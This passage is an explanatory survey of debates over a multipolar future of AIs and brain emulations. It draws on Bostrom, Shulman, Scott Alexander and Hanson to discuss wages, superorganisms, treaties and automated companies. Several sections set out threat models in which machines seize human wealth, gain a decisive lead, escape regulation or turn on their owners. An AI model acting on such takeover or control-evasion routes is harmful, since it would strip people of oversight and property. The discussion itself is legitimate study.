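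Bostrom regarded political organisation as another advantage people have over horses, because a "human-run government" could tax profits or sell public land to support its citizens. He did not explain what would keep the government human-run once its citizens stopped working, or why it would go on paying them. This is the main question Kulveit and colleagues raised in 2025, and it can't be answered with the calculation about pensions.

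### How the heirs become poor

These fortunes could disappear if the population grew. Bostrom imagined clans that start with different amounts of property and choose how much to save and how many children to have. One clan spends its wealth and joins the poor. Another invests but has as many children as it can. If its wealth doubles every ten years and its membership doubles every five, then after 50 years it has 32 times the wealth and 1,024 times the members, so wealth per member has fallen to 1/32 of what it was. Eventually its members become so poor that they die almost as fast as they reproduce. A third clan has fewer children and gets richer per person.

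Taxing the third clan to help children born into the others, who did nothing to deserve their poverty, has the same drawback as paying every emulation a grant: the money ends up supporting more people at subsistence. A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 17* thought it would also be difficult to keep the common principles that everyone may vote, nearly everyone may reproduce, and nobody may buy an election, since a rich emulation could make a million copies of herself and gain a million votes.

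In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, the notes for the following week, a reader proposed treating all the copies of one person as a single citizen with one vote and one basic income. The copies would share that income, so making more of them would bring no extra public support. Others asked who would protect a copy from abuse by the rest of its group, and who would stop efficient groups from taking property from less efficient ones. The proposal assumed a monopoly on power that could enforce the law, and a critic pointed out that this leads back to a singleton.

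Bostrom thought that biological people in a Malthusian future might be both very poor and idle. Suppose that someone needs $1 a day to live, gets 90 cents from savings and can earn 1 cent an hour. If each hour of work makes her eat 2 cents' worth of extra food, ten hours would earn her the missing 10 cents but add 20 cents to her food bill, so she is better off resting. People might take drugs to stunt their growth and slow their metabolism so that they cost less to keep alive. In the extreme case, they might be barely conscious brains in vats, saving up to pay a robot technician to clone them, while AI trustees managed their money and political interests.

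*Superintelligence 18* calls this poverty possible but not especially likely, because people would do quite well if they had some capital, kept most of it and did not have too many children. That seems right for the first few generations, since human families grow slowly. Theft is a more immediate danger, and Bostrom thought machines might transfer people's wealth to themselves well before the population caught up with the economy.

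He also cited Shulman, who had given an earlier version of Caplan's warning about fast minds. If events among such minds happen a thousand times faster, a person who expects to live another 50 years is relying on 50,000 years of digital history passing without a disaster.

### The minds that do the work

Conscious workers might greatly outnumber people, in which case their welfare could matter more than anything else in this economy. Bostrom doubted that it would make much difference whether they were slaves or free employees, because a free worker on a subsistence wage could afford only her hardware, which is all a slave's owner would pay for. A law that raised wages might not help either, because investors could select workers who like giving money to their employer, and perhaps alter their minds to strengthen the tendency. If the legal wage were $20 and the hardware cost $5, such a worker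 would hand back $15.

Hanson objected in the comments on *Superintelligence 18* that most people in history have been poor without living like slaves. Poor emulations would work long hours, but they need not feel pain, cold or hunger, and their surroundings could look luxurious to us. The objection to calling them slaves is fair, because Bostrom's comparison is mainly about money, and a free worker can leave a cruel employer, though she would have to find another before her rent was due.

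Many of these workers would have very short lives. Bostrom thought a shop assistant might need to remember only the last twenty minutes, so employers could easily replace her with a fresh copy, as Shulman had described. Someone writing a book would need to keep her memories for longer. A few customer service agents might train for years with coaches, and employers would then make millions of copies of the best ones each day. A typical copy would remember graduating at the top of his class, going on holiday, sleeping well and hearing a rousing speech. He would know he was going to die that evening but would not mind much, because employers would have chosen workers who felt that way.

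Frequent resets would also help with security. An employer could test a saved copy by repeatedly tempting it to steal or rebel, then use only copies of a version that passed. A copy that ran long enough might start to think differently, so the employer would delete it before it had time to conspire.

### Would they enjoy it?

Bostrom argued that owners could adjust how a worker feels with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so workers would be as happy as was most profitable. Their happiness would depend on which mood gets the most work done, so it would be a mistake to predict it by imagining oneself in the job.

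The evidence from people is mildly encouraging. In international surveys, they rate their happiness at about 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which suggests that moderate happiness was useful to human ancestors. But it may have been useful because cheerfulness showed others that a person was healthy and had friends. An employer who could inspect a worker's mind would not need that signal. Cheerful workers might also daydream more and make more mistakes than anxious ones.

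Bostrom compared the worst case to running on a steep treadmill for 49 years with no break until death. In his best case, workers are most productive when they are eager and joyful, and they spend their days in virtual palaces or on beaches. He did not claim that either was likely. He wanted someone to be able to intervene if things went badly, and he wanted workers to be able to die if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. An owner whose most productive workers were miserable would have a reason to oppose both safeguards.

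Suffering might disappear later because machines would no longer need feelings to motivate them. An AI could choose its actions by calculating how well each would serve its goals, without pleasure or pain. Bostrom also repeated his 2004 argument about outsourcing, and called a rich society with nobody conscious in it "a Disneyland without children".

### A second leap

Bostrom also doubted that a world with many powers would stay that way. One of them might make a second technological leap large enough to let it defeat the others. If the first superintelligent minds were emulations, for example, the leap might come when they invented an AI that could improve itself.

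A three-day lead in creating emulations could give a project a useful advantage if its emulations do research a thousand times faster than people, because they would do about eight years of work in that time. Without such a speedup, the lead may be too short to use. The lead would matter less if spying also became a thousand times faster. The leading project might be more willing to attack, too, since digital minds could keep backups and would have less to fear from retaliation.

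### Groups of copies that act as one

A singleton could also grow out of the self-sacrificing groups of copies that Shulman called superorganisms. His 2010 paper gives several reasons why a copy might agree to its own deletion even if employers had not altered its mind.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, rather than being strictly the same person. In one of his examples, a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one somewhere else. In a survey of philosophers about this case, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. A copy who agreed with Parfit might think of deletion as losing a day's memories. As Shulman recognised, deletion is not quite the same case, because the traveller has a successor, while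 a deleted copy may leave only siblings who never had her memories of that day.

A copy might also see deletion as death and accept it for a cause. Shulman suggested that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Even someone who cares only about her own future could create copies like these. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she has a reason to make them care equally about each other.

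A group of emulations willing to be deleted would be more productive. It could always use rested copies, and it could teach a thousand copies by different methods, keep the best student and delete the others. It could test changes to the brain software in the same way. Shulman expected most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might work, and the group could then copy the improved mind. The group could profit from the result without patents, because its members could agree not to make so many copies that their wages collapsed.

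In Hanson's market, where wages only just cover the hardware, a small advantage would be enough to drive out everyone else. Suppose that an ordinary emulation earns $10 an hour and spends all of it on hardware. A member of a superorganism does $12 worth of work in the same time, so her group can offer $11 for the hardware and still make a profit. The ordinary emulation can't match the offer and loses the hardware she runs on. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could become most of the emulation population in an unregulated market. In a talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the argument to intelligent software in general, so it does not depend on anyone copying a brain.

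A country could ban superorganisms, but its economy might fall behind that of a neighbour that allowed them within weeks. Shulman expected other countries to drop their bans or come under the neighbour's influence. He thought a society of superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. He imagined a surprise attack that would destroy an enemy but provoke retaliation that killed 90 percent of the attackers. Selfish individuals would each face a 90 percent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies it could soon replace, as it routinely did every day.

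Bostrom added that laws against deleting emulations without their consent would increase a superorganism's advantage, because its members would volunteer for deletion. A firm whose emulations insisted on living would have to support them forever, even after their skills became obsolete. He also pointed out that copying a person does not by itself create a shared aim. If Bob is selfish, his copy is selfish too, but cares about himself and not about Bob.

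In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubted that superorganisms would grow to cover the world. Families and firms have often enforced loyalty on a small scale, but nations have managed this much less. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A group that keeps deleting members to stop their values from diverging also loses the benefit of their experience. Hanson therefore expected organisations to become only somewhat larger. Shulman's hardware example supports that conclusion, but the inference from a successful firm to a world power depends much more on his argument about countries.

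Shulman thought that superorganisms would make a singleton with terrible values more likely but endless competition less likely. A government could staff its police with billions of copies of one carefully tested officer, enough to assign one to watch each of the other residents. It could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to run a permanent tyranny.

### Peace by treaty

Superorganisms might also find it easier to make treaties. In Shulman's scheme, each side would send some of its copies to joint inspection teams. The inspectors could send out only short, public messages, and both sides would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so they would forget the secrets they had seen.

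Bostrom was less sure that inspection would get easier, since digital minds could design a weapon with almost no physical trace. Lie detectors might help, but a leader could order a secret weapons programme, erase her memory of the order and then pass the test. States could guard against this by testing their officials all the time, provided they began before anyone had arranged to cheat.

Even if inspectors caught a party cheating, someone might have to punish it. The parties could jointly design an enforcement agency stronger than any of them, but such an agency would be a singleton. They would also have to agree on how to divide the gains. If a deal is worth $1 and each of two parties insists on 60 cents, they cannot agree. A machine that could prove it would never accept less than 99 percent might get almost everything, unless the other party had already proved that it would refuse unfair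 offers. Bostrom expected that if the powers were ever going to agree, they would probably do so quickly. Otherwise one side might win a war, or the fighting might never end.

### How obedient are the machines?

The chapter's assumptions about control vary. When Bostrom discusses the clans, he allows that the control problem (how to make a superintelligent machine do what its makers want) may be unsolved. In that case, machines would earn more on their investments than people could, and their share of all wealth would approach 100 percent. If people had completely solved the problem, they could have machines manage their savings and earn just as much.

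In discussing the workers, Bostrom supposes that methods for choosing a machine's motives "have presumably been perfected" and that a new worker joins a stable society of law-abiding superintelligent agents. Owners can therefore get loyal workers, but Bostrom does not settle in this chapter whether the owners are people.

Several of the bad outcomes could happen even if the machines were obedient. A clan with perfectly loyal machines can still have too many children, and loyal workers can still be miserable. The richest owners would be those who saved the most, whom Bostrom called "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge". In this part of the chapter he comes close to claiming that control is not enough, but he writes mostly about population and selection, and much less about governments that no longer need their citizens.

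### Why Bostrom did not trust a balance of power

Chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* had already considered whether society could restrain a machine's behavior. Bostrom compared the machine to a charitable foundation that has become more powerful than the billionaire who set it up. Even if its directors ignore her wishes, the foundation has reasons to obey the law and pay its staff properly. A machine surrounded by equally powerful rivals might behave well for similar reasons.

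This works only if no machine gets far enough ahead to ignore the others. Unless progress was slow, people might have to hold back the leading projects so that all of them finished together. A machine that could not take over the world could still spend its share of resources on something worthless. Bostrom compared this to letting a random word generator choose a foundation's mission, which would not threaten humanity but would waste the foundation's money. He did not expect machines to pick up human values just by living among people, because most agents have a reason to keep the goals they already have.

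Bostrom ends Chapter 11 by warning that having many powers leaves the original control problem unsolved and might make things worse by adding coordination failures. He then returns to how to control a single superintelligence. In Chapter 14, he calls it "very doubtful" that a multipolar outcome is desirable.

### The case for many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later argued in a draft called "The Polarity Problem" that humanity would probably be safer with many superintelligences than with one. They supposed that each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values. Humanity would then have a 90 percent chance of having no powerful ally if only one existed, whereas about a tenth of a large number would share its values. People might also survive by joining alliances, as small countries do.

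This depends on the chances being fairly independent. If every developer used the same flawed training method, all the machines might turn out badly, and a hundred would be little better than one. It also depends on how much of the future people need. A guaranteed tenth of the world's resources and a 10 percent chance of all of them are worth the same on average, but the guaranteed tenth is much better for people who mainly want to survive in comfort. Bostrom himself wrote that agents with limited wants would prefer a guaranteed share to a fight for everything. He was more concerned with how much of the future would go to waste, so the two positions conflict less than they seem.

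Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein called their judgement tentative because people might die in a long war between machines. The machines they consider also seek power for themselves. If all the machines obeyed their owners, adding more machines would spread power only if more people owned them.

Most of the draft is about how to keep one machine from defeating the rest. In its simplest model, the leader wins if it can prepare an attack before its rival has caught up and prepared a defence. Suppose an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the rival is 51 days behind. The rival is ready on day 101, one day too late. If both machines had less computing power, so that an attack took 150 days and a defence 75, the rival would be ready on day 126 and would survive.

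Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggested limiting the machines' resources and fixing weaknesses in their software in advance. More projects would also help, because the gaps between them would be shorter. But they were not sure this would make people safer overall, since more projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such machines at all.

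## Scott Alexander's essays on competition and automated companies, 2014–2016

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, read *Superintelligence* in July 2014 and finished a long essay on competition, *Meditations on Moloch*, the same month. Alexander (2014) argued that fish farmers, garment factories and armies can all get into the same kind of trouble, and that technology will probably make it worse. Moloch is an ancient god to whom people supposedly sacrificed children. Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and used it for any system that keeps causing harm that nobody in it wants.

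His more technical term is a multipolar trap. In such a trap, people are competing for something, and one of them gets more of it by giving up something else that they all value. The others have to give that up too or fall behind. Once they all have, nobody is ahead and what they gave up is gone. For instance, if both parents in every family take jobs to bid more for a house near a good school, each family gets the same house as before and has less time at home.

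### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's clearest example is a lake with 1,000 fish farms, each with a different owner. A farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's waste completely.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
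|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

The first owner to disconnect his filter, Steve, saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste. He is $299 better off, and the other 999 owners are each $1 worse off. Each of them then faces the same choice. By the time 400 have disconnected, even Steve earns less than the $700 he started with, but he would still lose $299 by reconnecting alone. If the other owners sign a pact, one owner can refuse, make $999 and tempt the rest to copy him.

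For a while, though, nobody has to pollute to stay in business. With 400 polluters on the lake, an owner who cares about the water and keeps filtering still makes $300 a month. Filter users lose money, and eventually have to close, only when more than 700 owners have disconnected their filters. Alexander also imagines rats on a crowded island, where selection works from the start. Some rats give up making art to spend more time looking for food, fewer of them die, and after enough generations no rat makes art. The fish farmers are the more hopeful case, since the early polluters could change their minds without being ruined.

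### Mergers, fines and cows

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objected that people escape such traps all the time, because rivals usually meet again and can punish one another, and companies can merge. For example, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were competing so hard that many PayPal staff worked 100-hour weeks, but in March 2000 the companies agreed to merge because they feared a financial crash would ruin them both.

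Mergers would also keep the lake clean. An owner of several farms saves $300 by disconnecting one filter but loses $1 at each of her farms, so with more than 300 farms she is better off leaving it on. Three owners with about 333 farms each would therefore leave their filters on without any pact. They could also agree on a higher price for fish much more easily than a thousand owners could.

Punishment is less promising with a thousand owners. If they would all disconnect as soon as Steve did, he would gain $299 for one month and then lose $700 every month. But carrying out the threat would cost each of them $699 a month, while Steve was costing each of them only $1, so he might reasonably doubt it.

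The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented better methods in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of communities that share pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this by counting cows. The book also covers the fishers of Alanya, who rotated fishing spots daily. In the arrangements that lasted, it was usually clear who belonged, the users could change the rules, the monitors answered to the users, and penalties began small.

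The fish farmers could copy this fairly cheaply. If each pays $5 a month, they have $5,000 a month for inspectors. If the inspectors catch one polluter in ten each month, a $3,000 fine costs a polluter $300 a month on average, slightly more than the $299 he gains.

Ostrom's evidence shows that people can often escape these traps without a government. This would not have surprised Alexander, who listed guilds, friendships, religions and students who shun cheats, along with governments, among the things that keep people out of traps. But each of Ostrom's cases was within a single country and involved between 50 and 15,000 people, and some failed, including some fisheries in Turkey. There are few leading AI developers, which should help them to agree, but some are in rival countries with no common court to enforce a fine. It is also much harder to see what a computer is doing than to see an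 extra cow on a shared pasture.

### What has held competition back

Alexander gave four reasons why so much art and friendship has survived despite such widespread traps. He thought technology could undo each of them.

One is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and breed. Alexander thought people were living through such a period, and that minds able to copy themselves would end it.

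Physical limits also restrain cruelty, since a slave owner who refuses to feed his slaves or let them sleep gets less work out of them. Alexander expected drugs to weaken these limits and robots, which need neither food nor sleep, to remove them. Hanson was less convinced that efficient workers would lose their human habits, and pointed out in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em* that breaks and wandering thoughts seem to make people more productive.

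The third restraint is that competitors often have to please people. Alexander imagines a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that would do almost anything to cut costs but still has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. If five people apply for every job, the owners can treat workers worse. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the owners no longer have any commercial reason to care how the workers are doing.

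This is the economic part of the argument Kulveit and colleagues made eleven years later. Alexander's account of politics is less similar to theirs. He thought democracy was vulnerable because what wins elections can differ from good policy, and better propaganda would widen the gap. He also thought competition among ideas favors those that people repeat, rather than those that are true. In the future he described, politicians still need votes and the voters are badly misled. He did not say that a government might stop needing its citizens' work or taxes, which is the main political claim in *Position*.

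The last restraint is coordination, which covers both governments and the arrangements Ostrom studied. Technology makes it easier for people to find one another and organise, but Alexander worried that it also allows markets nobody can trace or shut down. He added that a superintelligence would have more than half of all the power, so rules made by everyone else could not bind it. That is true of a machine with its own aims, but if the machine obeys an owner, the owner has the power and everyone else has to bargain with a person.

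### A gardener for everyone

A country could try to protect itself by banning dangerous research and controlling its companies. Alexander doubted that this would last, because the country would still face the armies, products and ideas of countries that had done neither. Like Bostrom, he concluded that only a singleton could stop the competition. He called the opposite of a trap a garden, and wanted a singleton to act as gardener for the whole universe.

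Alexander's gardener was a superintelligent AI that shares human values. He hoped it would improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up, then prevent any rival from appearing. People could then write music without worrying that somebody who didn't would replace them. He thought it would be a disaster if several such machines arrived together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later judged that many would probably be safer than one.

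Alexander also argued that an absolute monarch, having already won power, can in principle ignore the competitive pressures on everyone else and do what is best, although he may turn out to be as cruel as Caligula. In practice monarchs face competition too, because a king has to keep his generals and officials content or they will replace him. A machine that needed no generals would escape this pressure, but then nobody could remove it.

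Alexander's plan requires a machine that pursues the right goals for everyone. If the gardener only does what its owner wants, the owner becomes an absolute monarch who doesn't have to fear his generals. A machine with the right goals is much harder to build than Christiano's well-meaning assistant, and the plan allows only one chance to get it right.

### The argument with Nick Land

Alexander was also replying to the philosopher Nick Land, who used the name "Gnon", made from the initials of a phrase about nature and nature's God, for the natural laws that societies suffer for ignoring. Land thought people should obey these laws. Alexander agreed that ignoring them is harmful but denied that obedience makes anyone safe. A society that gives up everything its rivals have given up only matches them, and it will have to give up more when the next chance to gain an advantage appears. He also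 saw no reason to admire the results of selection, which include wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive.

Alexander and Land also disagreed about the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Alexander accepted it, so he thought the winners of a long competition might be brilliant and want nothing worth having. Land rejected it. Pollack explains in *Of Machines and Monkeys* that people who accept the thesis think gathering resources for its own sake confuses a means with an end, while its opponents dispute that there is a higher end for resources to serve. Someone who takes Land's side would therefore not think that an economy that grows only for the sake of growth has gone wrong.

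Land's prediction that every sufficiently intelligent machine will come to value intelligence above everything else does not answer Alexander's complaint. Even if the prediction is right, people who value music and friendship would still lose them.

### The battery company

Two years later, in the Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander described what an economy without human purposes might look like. He had mentioned the idea in a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, and he developed it in the essay because readers doubted it. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, and its chief executive wants a yacht. The company then changes in stages.

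| Stage | Who owns it | Who gives the orders | Who buys the batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | People saving for retirement | A human chief executive | A mother who needs a car |
| Robots and software replace the staff | The same people | A program that tries to raise the share price | The same mother |
| An automated fund buys the company | People with money in the fund | The program, which answers to the fund's program | Firms that transport raw materials |
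| Every company is like this | People, through many layers of funds | Programs that answer to other programs | Other automated companies |

At the second stage, shareholders could vote against replacing the staff. But each replacement makes them richer, and a shareholder with a hundred shares out of ten million has little reason to study the question. She can sell, but this doesn't stop the company. If a share pays $10 a year and protests push its price from $100 down to $90, a buyer who objects less gets a return of 11 percent instead of 10.

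At the third stage she has no vote in the battery company, because the fund owns the shares and its program casts the votes. Many people already own shares in a similar way, through a pension fund whose managers vote on their behalf. She can still take her money out, but at the fourth stage she could only move it to other automated funds.

Suppose the owners do organise and order the company to hire people again. If this raises the cost of a battery from $90 to $110 while a rival still sells at $100, the company loses its customers. The economy is then as automated as before, even though the owners controlled their company perfectly. To change that, the owners of all the companies would have to agree to hire people, which puts them in the same position as the thousand fish farmers.

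Alexander thought human shareholders would still be rich at the fourth stage, because people had put up the money for the first fund and would remain the "stockholders of last resort" however many funds owned other funds. They could collect dividends and buy yachts, even if none of them could say what most of the companies were for. He hoped that governments and charities might give everyone else a few shares, and thought the result would be very good for a time.

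### Who wants the steel?

An obvious objection is that somebody has to want what an economy makes. Graeme, one of the first commenters on Alexander's essay, couldn't see how an economy without outputs would arise. In Graeme's view, robots might replace managers and investors, but there would still be billions of consumers, or at least a few million extremely rich ones.

Alexander gave an example of two companies that need no consumers. One makes mining robots out of steel, the other uses the robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. Suppose a robot takes 10 tons of steel to build and produces 12 tons before it wears out. A hundred robots then produce enough steel for 120 new ones, and after ten rounds there are more than 600. If a robot took 14 tons to build, the companies would shrink unless somebody outside paid them. Whether such companies can survive without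 customers therefore depends on engineering. Real companies would also need energy, spare parts and land, and Alexander said he did not know whether a whole economy could work like this.

Alexander was more doubtful that anyone would start such a loop. He reasoned that the first companies existed to sell things to people, and later ones to supply those companies, so every company should serve some human wish, directly or indirectly. No investor wants a loop that never pays out. This is a decent argument, but an investor may be happy to own a loop that doesn't pay out yet. A patient owner who reinvests everything for a century would run the steel and robot companies exactly as they would run in a loop that never pays out. The only difference is whether she, or someone with a claim to her shares, is still around to stop the companies and spend the money.

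A loop might also form by accident. Two sellers' pricing programs once unintentionally pushed a book about fly genetics above $20 million because each set its price by the other's. Alexander also suggested that a company a hundred layers away from any consumer might serve people very badly if each layer slightly distorted the wishes of the one below. If each layer passed on 99 percent of what people wanted, the last would receive about 37 percent.

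Someone might create a non-human owner on purpose, such as an automated charity that pays for mathematical research. This did not worry Alexander, because a charity with 0.1 percent of the money would direct only 0.1 percent of the economy. But if the charity reinvested more of its income than people did, its share would keep growing, like that of Bostrom's agents who care only about growth.

### Companies without an office

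Alexander expected the good period to end because nobody would be able to regulate these companies. Companies already look for loopholes and sometimes capture their regulators, and he thought cleverer ones would do so more successfully. He imagined an automated version of Uber that takes payment in bitcoin and pays strangers to run its software. The government could arrest the programmer, but to stop the service it would also have to arrest every driver and passenger.

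This is more convincing for software than for batteries, because a government can find a factory or a mine and cut off its electricity. But even software is less independent than it looks. Alexander's real example was the DAO, a fund on the Ethereum network that had no managers and invested according to its members' votes. In June 2016, within weeks of the essay, someone used a flaw in its code to take about a third of its money. Within about a month, most of the people who ran the network agreed to change the records and undo the theft. They could still overrule the program because it ran on their computers. This might be harder if automated companies owned the computers.

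In the rest of the essay, the companies stop being controllable in the ordinary sense. A sufficiently powerful one might kill its own shareholders, because its instruction to maximise shareholder value doesn't require keeping them alive. Like Williamson's humanoids, it would be following the words of an order against the wishes of whoever gave it. The earlier stages are the ones relevant to obedient machines, and the harm in them is milder. In those stages, nobody directs the economy as a whole, and people without shares depend on gifts.

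Alexander did not expect any of this to happen. He thought superintelligence would probably appear in a laboratory before anyone had built an economy around it, and he considered the ascended economy likely only if Hanson's other assumptions held but the workers were not human-like. When he reposted *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, the source of the fish-farm example, on Slate Star Codex in 2017, he noted that it no longer completely reflected his views, though he did not think any of it was outright false.

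Kulveit and colleagues put less trust in the stockholders of last resort, because they expected automated companies to gain political influence. Alexander had mentioned companies taking over their regulators, but as a way to get around rules on pollution and labour. Companies could use the same influence to change the rules on who owns shares, and then even early investors might not collect their dividends.

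## Hanson's forecast of an emulation economy in The Age of Em, 2016

In 2016 Hanson turned his 1994 argument about copied minds into a book. *The Age of Em* covers what emulations would earn and how they would marry, vote, build cities and swear. Hanson's economy is full of people, nearly all of them software, whereas people gradually drop out of Alexander's automated economy.

### How Hanson made the forecast

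Hanson assumed one new technology, cheap emulations, and used standard results from economics, sociology and engineering to predict what a world that had it would be like. When a question got hard, he moved on. In a talk on the book, he compared this approach to looking for keys under the lamppost.

To keep the questions manageable, Hanson assumed that engineers can copy an emulation, erase it or change its speed, but understand it too poorly to make more than small adjustments. He also assumed that many firms compete and that governments regulate little. He skipped most of the initial upheaval and described a time when everyone has got used to the change.

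Hanson said he was describing what would happen "if we did the least to avoid it", and told listeners who disliked that future to change it. In an exchange with Caplan at Econlib (2016), he wrote that his job was to keep important considerations in front of readers, not to make them like the emulations' world. Caplan replied that Hanson kept presenting that world favourably and then, when challenged, protested that he was only describing it. Caplan has a point, since the chapter summaries on the website of *The Age of Em* recommend speeding up the research on brain cells that emulation requires, but a reader can reject that advice and still use the forecast.

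### Growth, speed and wages

Hanson estimated the growth rate in two ways, one of them based on past growth. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people foraged, every 1,000 years while they farmed, and every 15 years since they industrialised. Each era therefore grew roughly 70 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

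The other way is to ask how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. Caplan's review at Econlib (2016) quotes Hanson's example of a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself completely in about five weeks. As in Hanson's 1998 model, the economy could manufacture workers as well as machines. Hanson settled on a doubling time of one month, which would make the economy about 4,000 times as large after a year.

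The typical emulation would think about 1,000 times as fast as a human. Running faster would cost proportionally more, and emulations would have to live closer together because signals take time to travel. At 1,000 times human speed, two emulations could talk naturally in virtual reality only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other. If they ran much more slowly, their jobs would change before they had made much use of their training. A month would feel like 83 years to the typical emulation, so an economy that looks explosive to humans would seem to her to change more slowly than today's economy seems to us.

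Hanson forecast that most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. He called all the copies of one person a clan. In talks he put the number of originals lower, at a few hundred, and compared them to Nobel Prize winners and Olympic gold medalists.

Short-lived copies, which Hanson called spurs, would do most of the work. An emulation makes them at the start of the working day. Each does a task that may take an hour of its own time, then ends or retires to a very slow, cheap speed. In Hanson's example, a plumber splits into 1,000 copies every day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues into the evening. The plumber remembers working two hours a day for 20 years. But if the surviving copy has 14 waking hours off, the copies together spend 2,000 hours working and 14 at leisure each day.

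As in the 1994 essay, people keep making copies until wages fall close to the cost of running a copy. Hanson thought 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs, and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, would be enough to bring almost all wages down to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. The era would last only a year or two in human time, which is one or two thousand years for a typical emulation. Hanson did not try to forecast what would come after it.

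### What happens to the humans

Humans would all have to retire at once. As a group they could afford it, since they would own everything at the start and the economy would be doubling every month. As in 1994, Hanson expected their wealth to grow fast but their share of the world's wealth to fall. For instance, if human wealth grew by 80 percent a month while the economy grew by 100 percent, after a year humans would be more than 1,100 times as rich but own only 28 percent of everything.

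Caplan thought it was bizarre to call such people marginalized. He compared them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, who never assemble a car but don't feel left out. Hanson replied in the comments that controlling emulations would not always be easy, and told a reader to consider how much control shareholders have over public companies today. Control would be harder at these speeds, because the emulated managers would experience a thousand years between annual shareholders' meetings.

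Hanson expected emulations to leave human property alone mainly because people today don't kill retirees and take their savings. Some people are fond of retirees, and everyone relies on the same courts and banks, which such theft would threaten. Emulations would also retire one day. They would then run slowly and live on savings, so they would be vulnerable in much the same way as humans.

Caplan answered with a version of his warning about fast generations. He gave each generation a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and put the total at around 40 percent per human year. That total requires about 100 generations a year, more than emulations would have at Hanson's typical speed. If each generation lasted 25 years of their own time, a human year would contain 40 generations, and the chance of seizure would be about 18 percent in the first year and a third over two years. Hanson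 replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. After the two debated in public that October, Caplan reported at Econlib (2016) that Hanson gave a 30 percent chance of emulations exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent.

Hanson said in the talk that people who own nothing when the change comes would "be out of money and starve" without insurance or some sharing arrangement. He noted that some societies have made such arrangements and others haven't, and he expected the future to vary in the same way. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he warned that the change could take as little as five years once it began, so people should get their assets or insurance beforehand.

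Hanson later described a version of this insurance for AI in general in a post on Overcoming Bias. Someone splits $100 worth of a global index fund into two certificates. The first becomes the fund share if machines suddenly take most jobs before a set date, and the second does if they don't. Together they are always worth $100, so the person who splits them takes no risk. Workers buy the first and investors buy the second. Hanson estimated that insuring a $30,000 job would cost about $300 a year if the worker had a 1 percent chance each year of losing it this way.

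At that price, though, $300 buys a payout of about $30,000, or one year's wages for someone who may never work again. The payout would soon grow into a fortune if it were invested in an economy that doubles every month. At a return of 5 percent a year, it would bring in only $1,500 annually, and the worker would have needed to buy about twenty times as much cover to replace their wages.

### Would emulations be slaves?

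Caplan doubted that the emulations would rob anyone, because he thought they would be too docile. Caplan (2016) argued that a large majority would effectively be slaves with little human personality. He thought most people would not see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would choose whose brains to copy, and out of self-interest they would pick obedient people.

Caplan thought slave owners were historically held back by not knowing how much each slave could do. An owner who executed every slave below the 90th percentile of output would lose nine tenths of his workforce. The owner of an emulation could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death and record what they achieved. He could then punish any later copy that achieved less. Caplan didn't find this terrible, since he doubted that emulations would be conscious.

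Hanson read up on the history of slavery and answered in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias. Even where slavery was common, slaves were usually a minority, and he put them at about 10 percent of the Roman Empire's population. Owners relied on pain mostly for simple work such as rowing galleys and picking cotton. For jobs that needed judgement or a pleasant manner, they more often let slaves make decisions and keep some of their earnings. Hanson expected most emulations to have complex jobs. He also pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first emulations would be successful people who had volunteered and did not expect to be enslaved.

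Like Bostrom, Hanson argued that subsistence wages leave little to gain from owning a worker. If the hardware costs $10 an hour and a free emulation charges $10.50, an owner saves 50 cents an hour but has to pay for guards. The argument is weaker at the top of Hanson's range, where a free worker might charge $40. Some of the extra $30 would pay for training and rest that a slave also needs, but an owner could probably keep part of it.

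Caplan objected that research on motivation mostly studies people who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they produced a bomb quickly under threat of death. This is only one case, and Caplan conceded that Soviet slave labour was normally unproductive. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, pointed out that a human owner who checked on his workers once a day would leave them alone for nearly three years as they experienced it. Managers who think that fast would need a lot of freedom, and a company that refused it would be too slow to compete.

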